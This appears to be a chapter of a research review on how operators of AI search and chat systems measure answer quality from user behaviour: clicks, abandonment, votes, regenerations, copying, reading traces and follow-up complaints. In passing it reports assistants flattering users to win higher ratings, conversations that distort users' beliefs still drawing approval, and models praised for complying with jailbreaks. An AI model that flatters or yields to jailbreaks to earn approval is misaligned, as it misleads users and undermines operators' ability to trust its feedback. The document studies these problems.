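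It is hard to tell whether a second query is a rewording of the first. A simple test is whether it shares a word with the first and arrives within five minutes. In a week of logs, queries followed by such a query had a click rate 39% below average. But the test can also match queries that express different needs, such as "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city", which share four words out of five. Hassan and colleagues reduced this problem by treating "new york city" as one unit, so that the two queries share only half their content. The simple test also fails when someone looks up the heights of several celebrities in a row, because the queries are similar, close together and get no clicks, yet each may have succeeded.

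A second dataset, in which 218 people rated their own searches, shows how exploration differs. People succeeded in 90% of tasks with one query and 71% of tasks with five, so a long series of queries suggests difficulty but usually ends in success. In unsuccessful tasks people kept rephrasing the same words, while in successful ones the last query tended to differ more from the one before, often because it used a term from a page the user had just read. One person looking for practice tests for the GRE, an admissions exam, found the name "powerprep" on a page and searched for it next.

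The same comparison should work for AI search if the operator has stored the answer. If an answer about Padua mentions the congress centre and the user then searches for hotels near it, they are building on the answer. If they instead search for "SIGIR 2025 exact dates", they are probably still trying to get what they first asked for. Neither query shows which document was responsible.

### Leaving because the page answered the question

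Users may leave a search without clicking or refining the query because the results page itself met their need, as it typically does for a currency conversion. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. They argued that search engines, which had long treated a query without a click as a failure, were often wrong to do so.

The three researchers, all at Google, sampled queries from 2008 that were followed by no click or further query within 24 hours. They first judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. In the United States, the answer was certainly or possibly yes for 54.8% of abandoned mobile queries and 31.8% of abandoned computer queries. The rates were lower in China and Japan, but mobile had the higher rate in all three countries. They then checked the pages Google had returned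 and found that, across the three countries, the page clearly or possibly contained the answer for 70% of the answerable mobile queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. The researchers didn't know what any user had wanted, so these figures estimate how often abandonment *could* have been good.

Written answers have since made many more queries answerable on the page. The browsing data mentioned earlier, from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), included the addresses panel members visited but not what the pages showed. To identify AI summaries, the researchers repeated all 68,879 distinct searches in April, a few weeks after the panel had made them, and found a summary on 12,593. Some of the original pages must have differed from the repeated ones. This would usually make searches with and without summaries look more alike than they were,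 so the true gap in clicks may be wider than the one reported earlier.

In the regression by Chapekis and colleagues, a summary was associated with about 60% higher odds of ending the session for plain keyword searches, but only about 18% higher odds for searches that began with a question word. People who asked questions ended their sessions more often even without a summary, perhaps because of good abandonment, since Google already answered many simple questions on the page.

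Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, have since run a randomised experiment to test whether the summaries cause the missing clicks. They recruited 1,065 American desktop users, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension silently removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an overview, showing it reduced clicks on ordinary results from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a drop of 38%. On other searches, the groups clicked equally often. A later summary of the experiment, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, puts the reduction at 39.8%. It also reports that people who did click spent similar amounts of time on the sites in both groups, which gives no clear sign that the lost clicks were mainly careless ones.

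The two groups made the same number of searches and were equally satisfied when surveyed afterwards, but an operator judging quality by clicks alone would have seen a serious decline. The choice of measure matters more as more queries end without a click. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro that found as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website.

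### One log entry, three outcomes

Suppose three people ask when SIGIR 2025 opens, read the answer for 20 seconds and close the tab. The first reads the correct date, 13 July. The second gets an answer about the previous year's conference and gives up. The third reads the wrong date, 15 July, and books a flight. For all three, the log contains a query, an answer, no click and no further search.

Scrolling and timing can help separate the first person from the second. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft does this. Trained judges watched recordings of complete search sessions and labelled 6,904 queries. They judged 53.2% of the queries without a click successful, and 93.5% of those with one. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

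Microsoft then trained a model to predict the labels from behaviour alone. For a query without a click, the signs of success are that the user spends time on the results page, doesn't immediately scroll down or scan far down the page, and doesn't struggle with a reworded query. On these queries, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on good and bad cases) was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.45 for the company's previous rule.

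The third person would probably pass this test, because they read calmly, didn't scroll and didn't search again, and the judges inferred success from behaviour of this kind. Such errors may be common where people most need accuracy. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues, who found that AI Overviews appeared on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. Citations may make the problem worse, because readers who are reassured by a link have less reason to open it. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that references significantly increased people's trust in AI search results, and that AI search cited significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search did.

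### Merging two rankings and letting clicks decide

Often an operator only needs to know which of two rankings is better. Interleaving merges the two into one list and counts the clicks on results from each. The system takes the top result from one ranking, then the top result from the other, and keeps alternating, skipping any result already on the list. Radlinski and Joachims used interleaving to test their query-chain model.

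| Position | Ranking A | Ranking B | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News article | Official announcement | News article |
| 2 | Official announcement | Venue page | Official announcement |
| 3 | 2023 proceedings | News article | Venue page |
| 4 | | | 2023 proceedings |

Suppose the user clicks the announcement and the venue page. The combined list, down to the lower of those two clicks, draws on the top two results of each ranking. A's top two include one of the clicked pages and B's include both, so B wins this query. A coin toss decides which ranking goes first for each query, so neither gains from position bias over many queries.

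On the Cornell library's search engine, the model trained on query chains beat the original ranking on 392 queries, lost on 239 and tied on 579. It beat a model trained on the same log without chains on 211 queries, lost on 160 and tied on 855. Both differences were statistically significant, and the second shows that using the chains helped.

In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008) asked whether simpler measures would work as well. On a live search engine for scientific papers, they made a good ranking worse in steps, for instance by swapping some top results with lower ones, so they knew in advance which rankings were better. They then measured each ranking separately in eight ways, including how often users abandoned a query, how often they reworded it, how many results they clicked and how soon they clicked. With the traffic available,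 none of the eight measures reliably reflected the known differences in quality, but two forms of interleaving did.

One reason is that people's clicking habits vary widely. In the regression by Chapekis and colleagues, someone one standard deviation above average in their tendency to click had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result, while an AI Overview roughly halved the odds. When different people see each ranking, this variation can hide a small difference in quality unless the groups are very large. Interleaving shows each person results from both rankings, so their habits affect both equally.

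Interleaving still depends on clicks. If the snippet of ranking A's top result answers the question, the user leaves without clicking and A gets no credit. Winning also shows only that one list was better than the other, and both may be poor.

### Comparing written answers

Engineers can merge two result lists because each result makes sense alone. Merging two written answers could produce one that gives 13 July in one sentence and 15 July in the next, which wouldn't help the user. If the user copied that answer, engineers couldn't tell from the log which half the user valued.

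The nearest equivalent is to show one person both answers and ask which is better. The operator has to randomise the answers' positions, hide which version wrote each one and display them at the same speed. To compare two sets of documents, both answers should also come from the same language model with the same random seed. Showing both answers keeps the advantage of comparing within one person, but it doubles the reading and changes what that person knows. Someone who sees both dates realises that one must be wrong and may check, but people normally see only one answer, so a person shown 15 July would have no such warning.

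Operators can instead give each version to a different group and compare an outcome that doesn't need clicks. RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, uses the rate at which people search again. *The Washington Post* ran such a test before launching its own AI search, and *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses the data from 37,561 readers. One group saw ordinary results, and the other saw an AI answer above them. The answer drew on the same articles and retrieval system as the results, so it was the main difference between the two versions. The analysis had to adjust for slight differences in the groups' earlier behaviour.

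Microsoft's deployed model is meant to provide a general outcome measure for such tests. The company averages the predicted success of all the queries in a session and compares this score between groups. In one test of a new ranking model, clicks rose but predicted good abandonment fell, and the overall score showed no significant change. Judged by clicks alone, the ranking model would have looked like a clear gain, but the engineers investigated further instead of releasing it.

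Hwang and colleagues compared the score with how often users returned to search, using 12 experiments in which the return rate had changed significantly. The score moved significantly in the same direction in seven, moved significantly in the opposite direction in one, and showed no significant change in four. Across about 4,000 other experiments, the score changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as the return rate did. This greater sensitivity makes tests faster, but the evidence that the score moves in the right direction comes mainly from the 12 experiments, and six of the seven agreements involved changes to ranking or presentation. Changes to the answer itself are harder to assess, because a longer answer makes people scroll more and stay longer whether or not it is better.

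## Votes, regenerations, copying and reading behaviour

Users can vote on a written answer, read it, copy some of its text or ask for another version, all without typing anything. Operators can log all four reactions, but each has several possible causes.

### What a vote may be about

The log entry for a vote contains the answer, the time and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user may have been judging whether the answer was correct, how fast it arrived, how it was phrased or whether it agreed with them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and asked those who had sent written comments which feedback they thought most useful. The most common themes were technical faults, including wrong information, and performance, including speed. By May 2024 ChatGPT offered a list of reasons after a thumbs-down, which makes the vote easier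 to interpret if the user picks one.

An assistant's tone and its agreement with people affect their ratings a good deal. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people held discussions with assistants that were sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree, to different degrees. They rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

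*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at real votes on Anthropic's assistant Claude, rather than ratings and choices in experiments. It flags conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs or steering them into actions that don't reflect their own values. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs that the harm had happened, users with distorted beliefs still voted more positively than average, but users whose actions or value judgements had been distorted voted much more negatively. A plausible reason is that people notice an action they regret but don't notice a false belief, like the traveller who votes for an answer with the wrong conference date.

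Hired raters don't solve the problem, because they may not want what the user wants. Microsoft tested whether open-source reward models, which learn from other people's judgements, could predict the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users of its Copilot assistant gave in their own conversations. The reward models had a weighted F1 score of 17.8 out of 100 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms), while GPT-4 scored 74.1 without being given any examples. Random guessing would normally beat 17.8, so the reward models' cut-off between good and bad was probably also wrong. Their scores have no natural zero under the Bradley-Terry formula.

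### Who votes, and what the count leaves out

Few answers receive a vote. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites a rate of 1–3% of users, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives 0.5–5% of interactions for deployed systems. But 76% of the ChatGPT users in the survey said they had voted at some point, and about half of those said they voted at least every other time they used it. These figures are self-reported, however, and the survey recruited many participants from enthusiast forums or after asking whether they gave feedback.

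In the survey, frequent users were somewhat more likely to vote, and about a third of the 78 people who had given no feedback didn't know they could. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, though that may reflect how they were recruited more than who votes.

Satisfaction affects who votes more than age or enthusiasm does, because unhappy users are more likely to vote. If 10,000 people each read one answer and 80% are satisfied, fewer than 80% of the votes are likely to be positive.

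| | Users | Share who vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 8,000 | 1% | 80 up |
| Dissatisfied | 2,000 | 6% | 120 down |

Only 40% of the votes are positive, half the true rate of satisfaction. In general, if *q* is the share of satisfied users, *a* the chance that a satisfied user votes and *b* the chance that a dissatisfied user does, then

share of thumbs-up = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

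An operator who knew that dissatisfied users were six times as likely to vote as satisfied ones could divide the 120 thumbs-down by six and get the correct satisfaction rate, 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. But the log doesn't contain that ratio, and the same votes would imply 67% satisfaction if the ratio were three, or 40% if it were one.

Votes can still show whether a new version is better, as long as voting habits stay the same. If satisfaction rose to 85%, the share of thumbs-up would rise from 40% to 49%. But if a redesign made the thumbs-up button easier to find, so that 2% of satisfied users pressed it, the share would rise to 57% with no improvement in the answers.

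Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a deployment where votes implied that 34% of answers were good and a correction raised this to 83%. The 83% is an estimate from an earlier description of their method, so it can't confirm that the method works. Their new test used about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They counted 62% of these as good and simulated voters who were up to ten times as likely to respond to a bad answer. The simulated votes implied that only 26% were good. Weighting each topic by its share of traffic instead of its share of votes raised the estimate only to 38%, because dissatisfied users vote more even within a topic.

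Their best model reached 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It did so by assuming in advance that about 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users are roughly two and a half times as likely to vote. These assumptions were close to the simulation's settings, which made the test easier. Morandi and Viswanathan say any operator can read such facts off a dashboard. But in the example above, the dashboard would show 1.5 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, while the ratio needed for the correction is 6. To find that ratio, the operator would have to learn how satisfied the silent users were, for example by surveying a random sample of them.

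Asking everyone for feedback more often may make them less satisfied, according to earlier research cited in the mouse study. A heart emoji, which Meta has used as a training signal, can record approval but not disapproval.

When few people vote, the results are also easy to manipulate. People may vote in bad faith to promote a source, damage a competitor or push the system towards a political view. In the example, 120 false thumbs-up, or about one for every hundred answers, would raise the positive share from 40% to 63%.

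### When a regeneration is a comparison

When a user asks for another answer, the system can log the query, both answers and their order. The user may have asked because the first answer was wrong or stopped halfway, or because they wanted a different style or were curious about what else the system would write. Someone who asks for three versions of a travel plan may like all of them, so counting each request as a thumbs-down could penalise answers they liked.

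A request to regenerate an answer provides a comparison only if the system records which version the user kept. In May 2023 ChatGPT prompted users after each regeneration to rate the new response as better, worse or the same. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, 63% of users had given this kind of feedback at some point, and 76% had voted. The survey didn't measure how many answers people regenerated. A rating of "better" or "worse" gives a reward model a pair to train on, while "the same" shows that the request wasn't a complaint about the first answer in particular. By May 2024 ChatGPT also sometimes showed users two responses to choose between.

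Without such a question, an engineer has to infer the user's choice from what they do next. Copying from the second answer is some evidence that the user preferred it. Stopping after the second answer is weaker evidence, because the user may have given up.

The order of the answers can also influence the choice. In the part of the mouse study where people saw one answer at a time, they preferred the current answer to the previous one in 70% of cases. The answers responded to successive questions, so the later ones may have been more useful, but the researchers regarded the preference as a bias and discarded some of the data to balance it.

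In AI search, regenerating an answer may also repeat the retrieval, and the study of ChatGPT's citations showed that repeated runs of one query often return different pages. If the first answer gives 15 July for the Padua conference and the second gives 13 July, the language model may have written more carefully the second time, or the retrieval may have found the official announcement only then. Two answers can be compared on their writing only if both draw on the same documents.

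### Copied and uncopied answers

A copy button records that the user took the text, but not where they put it. They may paste a paragraph into a report, or paste a date into another search engine to check it. Copying also depends on the task. People copy useful facts and drafts, but rarely copy a reply in a casual conversation, even if they like it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction for this. The work comes from Peking University and Xiaohongshu, the company behind RedNote. It assumes that people copy an answer if, and only if, they like it and are in a situation where they would copy an answer they liked:

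P(copy) = P(satisfied) × P(would copy if satisfied)

An uncopied answer then belongs to one of three groups. The user was dissatisfied but would have copied a good answer, was satisfied but wouldn't have copied anything, or was dissatisfied and wouldn't have copied anything. Together with the copied answers, this makes four groups. If *s* is the chance that the user was satisfied and *t* the chance that they would copy a satisfactory answer, the chance that an uncopied answer was satisfactory is

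*s*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *st*)

If *s* is 70% and 90% of satisfied users copy the answer to a given type of request, the absence of a copy lowers the estimate to 19%. In casual conversation, where perhaps 5% of them copy, it lowers the estimate only to 69%. The method trains one network to estimate *s* and another to estimate *t*, and uses the estimates to divide each uncopied answer among the three groups. It then retrains both networks on the result and repeats.

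The researchers tested this on three collections of rated answers, hiding the ratings and simulating which answers people would copy. They measured how much of the variation in the hidden ratings the reward model could explain. The model explained 12%, 15% and 55% when every uncopied answer was treated as bad, and 31%, 52% and 79% with the new method. The best competing methods came within three to five percentage points of the new method.

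The formula has the same structure as the examination model for clicks, and the same difficulty, because the copy rate in the log reflects only the product of *s* and *t*. With clicks, engineers can separate the two factors by showing one document at several ranks. They have no similar way to turn a factual question into small talk while keeping the answer the same. Wang and colleagues prove that their correction is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are right, but the log can't establish that they are. The simulation also assumes that every copy means approval, so a user who copies a doubtful date to check it would count as satisfied.

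### Training an answer writer on what searchers do

Baidu has trained a model that writes answers directly on such reactions. In *The Real, the Better*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) call the method reinforcement learning with human behaviours. Baidu placed a generated answer at the top of its search results and counted page views, clicks on the answer, likes and dislikes. The researchers took the logarithm of the counts so that a few very popular queries wouldn't dominate, then sorted them into levels. They collected about 100,000 examples, each with a query, an answer and users' behaviour in response.

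The team preferred a method that trains two language models against each other. They also tried the more obvious approach, which is to train a classifier to predict the behaviour from the query and answer, then use its predictions as a reward. The reward formula given earlier combines the counts into one score for this purpose.

The first model, the *generator*, receives a query and a text description of the reaction its answer should get, such as many likes and few dislikes, and writes an answer to match. The second, the *discriminator*, receives a query, an answer and a behaviour, and estimates the probability that the combination came from Baidu's real logs. It is trained to raise this probability for logged examples and lower it for generated ones. The generator's reward is the discriminator's estimate minus the drift penalty described earlier. As the discriminator gets better at detecting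 mismatches, the generator must produce answers that fit the requested behaviour more convincingly.

Suppose searchers usually like short answers that begin with the date and dislike rambling ones. If the generator is asked for an answer that would get many likes and produces a rambling one, the discriminator should rate the combination as unrealistic. The same answer would earn a high reward if the request had been for many dislikes. Disliked answers are therefore useful for training, which matters because strongly liked ones are rare. After training, the operator always requests the most favourable behaviour.

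The two models have to keep learning together. When the researchers froze the discriminator, its score for generated answers stayed at about 0.6 even when the answers improved.

Jiang and colleagues started with a Baidu model with 13 billion parameters and compared training on searchers' behaviour with conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which hired annotators choose between answers. Baidu's human evaluators found the two about equally good. The best system was trained first on the annotators' choices and then on searchers' behaviour. It beat the system trained only on annotators' choices on 19% of queries, lost on 6% and tied on the rest. It was also the only system to produce high-quality answers at least 60% of the time. A system that added the simpler classifier method instead won 22% of comparisons but lost 15%.

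GPT-4's judgments differed from the human evaluators'. They showed no significant gain from adding searchers' behaviour to either starting point, but a large gain from the annotators' choices that didn't appear in the human evaluators' direct comparisons. The evaluators' experience with Baidu's rating criteria is a reason to give their verdict more weight. Neither test measured whether searchers liked the new answers more, although the training signal came from their reactions.

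These behaviours are also imperfect signals of answer quality. Page views mostly reflect how many people typed the query, which has little to do with the answer. The discriminator learns to recognise popular answers, whether or not they are true.

Li and colleagues use this method in Baidu's later AI search system to train the Writer, the component that composes the final answer. Before that, they train the Writer separately to use and cite documents and to ignore irrelevant ones. The discriminator receives the answer but not the documents used to write it, so a dislike caused by a bad source still affects the Writer's training.

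### Mouse and eye movements

People who press no feedback buttons still leave traces as they read, such as mouse and eye movements. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* tested in 2026 whether these traces reveal which answer a person likes. The study recruited 83 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the data of 59 after a quality check. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. They saw either one answer at a time or two side by side, written by models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet, and gave their preferences. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used each worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

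The researchers trained models on 695 side-by-side comparisons to predict which answer the worker had preferred. Some models used only the text, while others used the lengths of the texts and reading behaviour, such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models to favour the answers that people had apparently preferred. GPT-4.1-mini scored the resulting answers from 1 to 10.

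| Information used | Correct predictions | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Eye movements | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements | 63% | 0.35 |
| Both | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The best predictor was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 64% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers selected the most informative features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

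The training results are harder to explain. Adding mouse movements nearly tripled the gain from text alone, but adding eye movements as well cut that gain by almost half, even though they had slightly improved the predictions. The researchers suspect that the models had learned from noise in the webcam data. Training on the workers' stated preferences also worked less well than training on guesses about those preferences based on mouse movements. Unlike the stated preferences, the guesses came with a degree of confidence, which the training method used to give clear cases more weight. The gain from mouse movements may therefore be partly due to the training method. In a small check on 30 prompts, human raters also preferred the answers of a model trained on reading behaviour, but that model used both mouse and eye movements rather than mouse movements alone, which had produced the largest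 gain.

The signals were much weaker for single answers, which are what AI search normally shows. The researchers could explain only about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5 that workers gave these answers. Reading behaviour seems to be more informative when people divide their attention between two texts. People reading on a phone also produce no mouse data.

The study raises privacy concerns. Unlike votes, mouse movements aren't a deliberate message to the operator, and a website can record them without asking for access to any device, whereas eye tracking needs the camera. The researchers obtained consent, stored no video and removed the workers' identifiers before releasing the data, and they warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent. The method also gives companies a reason to keep recording. Its predictor needs a reader's movements,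 so it can't assess an answer that nobody has read, and each further round of training requires recording more people.

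## Follow-up messages as feedback

A follow-up message can show what was wrong with an answer, which votes and wordless reactions rarely do. If an AI search system says a conference opens on 15 July and the user replies "No, it's the 13th", the user has rejected the answer, identified the error and proposed a correction. Users write such messages because they want a better answer, so operators get them without asking. But operators have to distinguish them from ordinary requests, and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from them.

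### Five kinds of reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divided this feedback into five kinds. They took the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations. The examples below are invented replies to the answer about Padua.

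| Kind | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "I meant the exact day SIGIR 2025 opens" | 37 |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Is that the tutorials or the main conference?" | 24 |
| Error with correction | Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, it opens on 13 July" | 18 |
| Error without correction | Points out an error and nothing more | "That date is wrong" | 13 |
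| Praise | Thanks the system or confirms the answer | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

A correction contains part of a better answer, while a bare complaint only marks the old answer as bad. When a user rephrases a question, the log holds two answers to the same need, which can be compared, though the later one isn't always better. A request for clarification is the mildest criticism, because it suggests that the answer was on the right track. But this category is mixed. The researchers' instructions for automatic labelling include the example "Are you sure?", which questions whether the answer is true. In search, that is a reason to recheck the sources, whereas a question about the tutorials only calls for more detail.

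Complaints outnumbered praise by about ten to one, but this doesn't mean most answers were bad. Users may get a better answer by correcting a model but gain nothing by thanking it, and many satisfied users just ask their next question.

### Finding feedback automatically

To search the whole collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and prompted it to copy out each piece of feedback and name its kind. On the conversations they had already read, it marked 134 passages. These included 58 of the 101 real cases, and it named the right kind for 38 of those 58. It never labeled praise as criticism or criticism as praise. When the researchers dropped the definitions and just asked for signs of satisfaction, the model marked 693 passages, none of them correct. It often copied out the user's original request, which can't be a reaction to an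 answer.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly wanted to compare models, and 34 from WildChat, where people got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples in its prompt, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. It classified 42% of all messages correctly. A program that flagged every message would have been right 67% of the time, because that share of the messages contained feedback.

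Newer models probably do better, but the task is difficult partly because people also disagree about the labels. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On whether a message contained feedback at all, kappa was 0.65 in the 2024 study and 0.70 in the work by Liu and colleagues. In one debatable case, a user said they were interested in how the model worked, got a general reply, and asked whether they could make one on their own computer. Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new request.

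Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to detect feedback and found it in 12.8% of about 149,000 WildChat conversations. Liu and colleagues, using a much smaller WildChat sample, found feedback in 30 of 34 conversations when counting only the second user message. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as feedback and how much GPT-4 missed.

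### Microsoft's satisfaction rubrics

Microsoft derived its categories from users' votes. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR). GPT-4 first reads conversations in which the user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, along with the vote. For each one, it lists up to three ways the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

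GPT-4 then condenses these notes into two short lists of criteria, or rubrics, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. The notes don't all fit into one prompt, so it works through them in batches and carries the rubric from each batch into the next. Finally, it compares new conversations, which have no votes, with the two rubrics and estimates how satisfied the user was. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a scoring prompt in this style. It requires the model to give the numbers of the criteria that the conversation meets, a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. An engineer can use this output to see whether a low score came from, for example, a factual error or an unwelcome style.

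In the Copilot test described earlier, Microsoft found that the rubrics raised GPT-4's weighted F1 score only from 74.1 to 77.4, so they are useful mainly for the explanations they provide. Copilot's users also often changed the subject after a mistake, a sign that the rubrics captured but the five kinds of reply leave out.

The method seems to transfer poorly. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested it on three other dialogue collections, where its scores ranged from 32 to 67 out of 100 depending on the collection and the measure. Part of the drop may come from a third label, "neutral", which SPUR wasn't designed to predict. The rubrics also describe how people who vote express themselves, and people who never vote may write differently.

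Shi and colleagues adapted the rubrics to WildChat, with nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between people. The team then made training pairs from the complaints. In each pair, the worse answer was the one the user had complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the better one after reading a summary of what the user wanted.

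### The case against training on feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model that had never learned to chat, on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 78% of the time. When they trained the original on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred its new answers 75% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on praise.

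Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 messages that had led to praised answers with 1,000 random ones from each collection, and found that the messages behind praised answers were slightly more toxic. In some of these conversations, users praised models for not refusing improper requests. Many of the requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and some users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A system trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn from these successful jailbreaks. However, while the requests behind praised answers were the least well specified in LMSYS-Chat-1M, they scored highest for quality in WildChat.

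They therefore concentrated on complaints and asked whether a model benefits from knowing *what* the user complained about. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised answers in two ways, once using the user's complaint and once answering the original request from scratch. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 rewritten answers of each type. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

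| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows such requests less closely. For example, someone who asks for a one-line answer with the conference dates doesn't want hotel advice, even if an earlier user complained that it was missing.

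### The reply, and judges that miss corrections

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback does help, but that the usual evaluation fails to show this. That evaluation uses an LLM judge, a language model that compares two answers in place of a person.

Researchers took 1,000 real complaints from public conversations and asked two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, to revise the criticised answers, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision resolved the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

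| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint resolved, revision without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Complaint resolved, revision with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the revision with feedback resolved it | 215 | 274 |
| Share of those cases in which the judge chose that revision | 34% | 54% |

Across all the real complaints, the judge preferred the revisions made without feedback, as an evaluation like that of Liu and colleagues would suggest. The new evidence is in the last row, which covers cases where only one revision fixed the problem. A good judge should nearly always choose that revision, but for the larger model this judge usually chose the one that didn't fix the problem.

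The team also ran a controlled version with known errors. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a model write four damaged versions of each, every one containing a different type of error. In one example, a database command that should have deleted inactive users deleted all users. With feedback that explained the fix, the larger model repaired 95.6% of the answers, compared with 86.3% without feedback, and the smaller model repaired 80.8%, compared with 49.2%. When only the revision with feedback had repaired the error, the judge chose it 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.8% for the smaller one.

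When an original answer and its damaged copy differed only in the added errors, the judge chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Revisions are harder to compare because they differ in many ways. Those made without feedback more often improved the style, and the judge seems to have given that too much weight. It also did worse on problems that a similar model couldn't fix unaided. A model that hasn't learned that the conference opened on 13 July can't correct a wrong date or identify which of two answers has the right one.

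The controlled test also compared different kinds of complaint. On a smaller sample, a message that located the problem without giving the fix raised the repair rate by about 6 percentage points for the larger model and 17 for the smaller one. A message like "Nope" raised it by about 3 and 10 points, respectively. For one type of error, reversing cause and effect, a bare "wrong" made the larger model slightly less likely to repair the answer.

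### How well the reply holds up

The increase from 70% to 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint by checking whether it did what the user asked. A revision written with the complaint in view is more likely to pass that check, even if the complaint is mistaken. If a user wrongly insists that the conference opens on 15 July, a revision that changes the date to 15 July counts as resolving the complaint but makes the answer worse. The controlled test avoids this problem because every complaint in it was meant to be correct.

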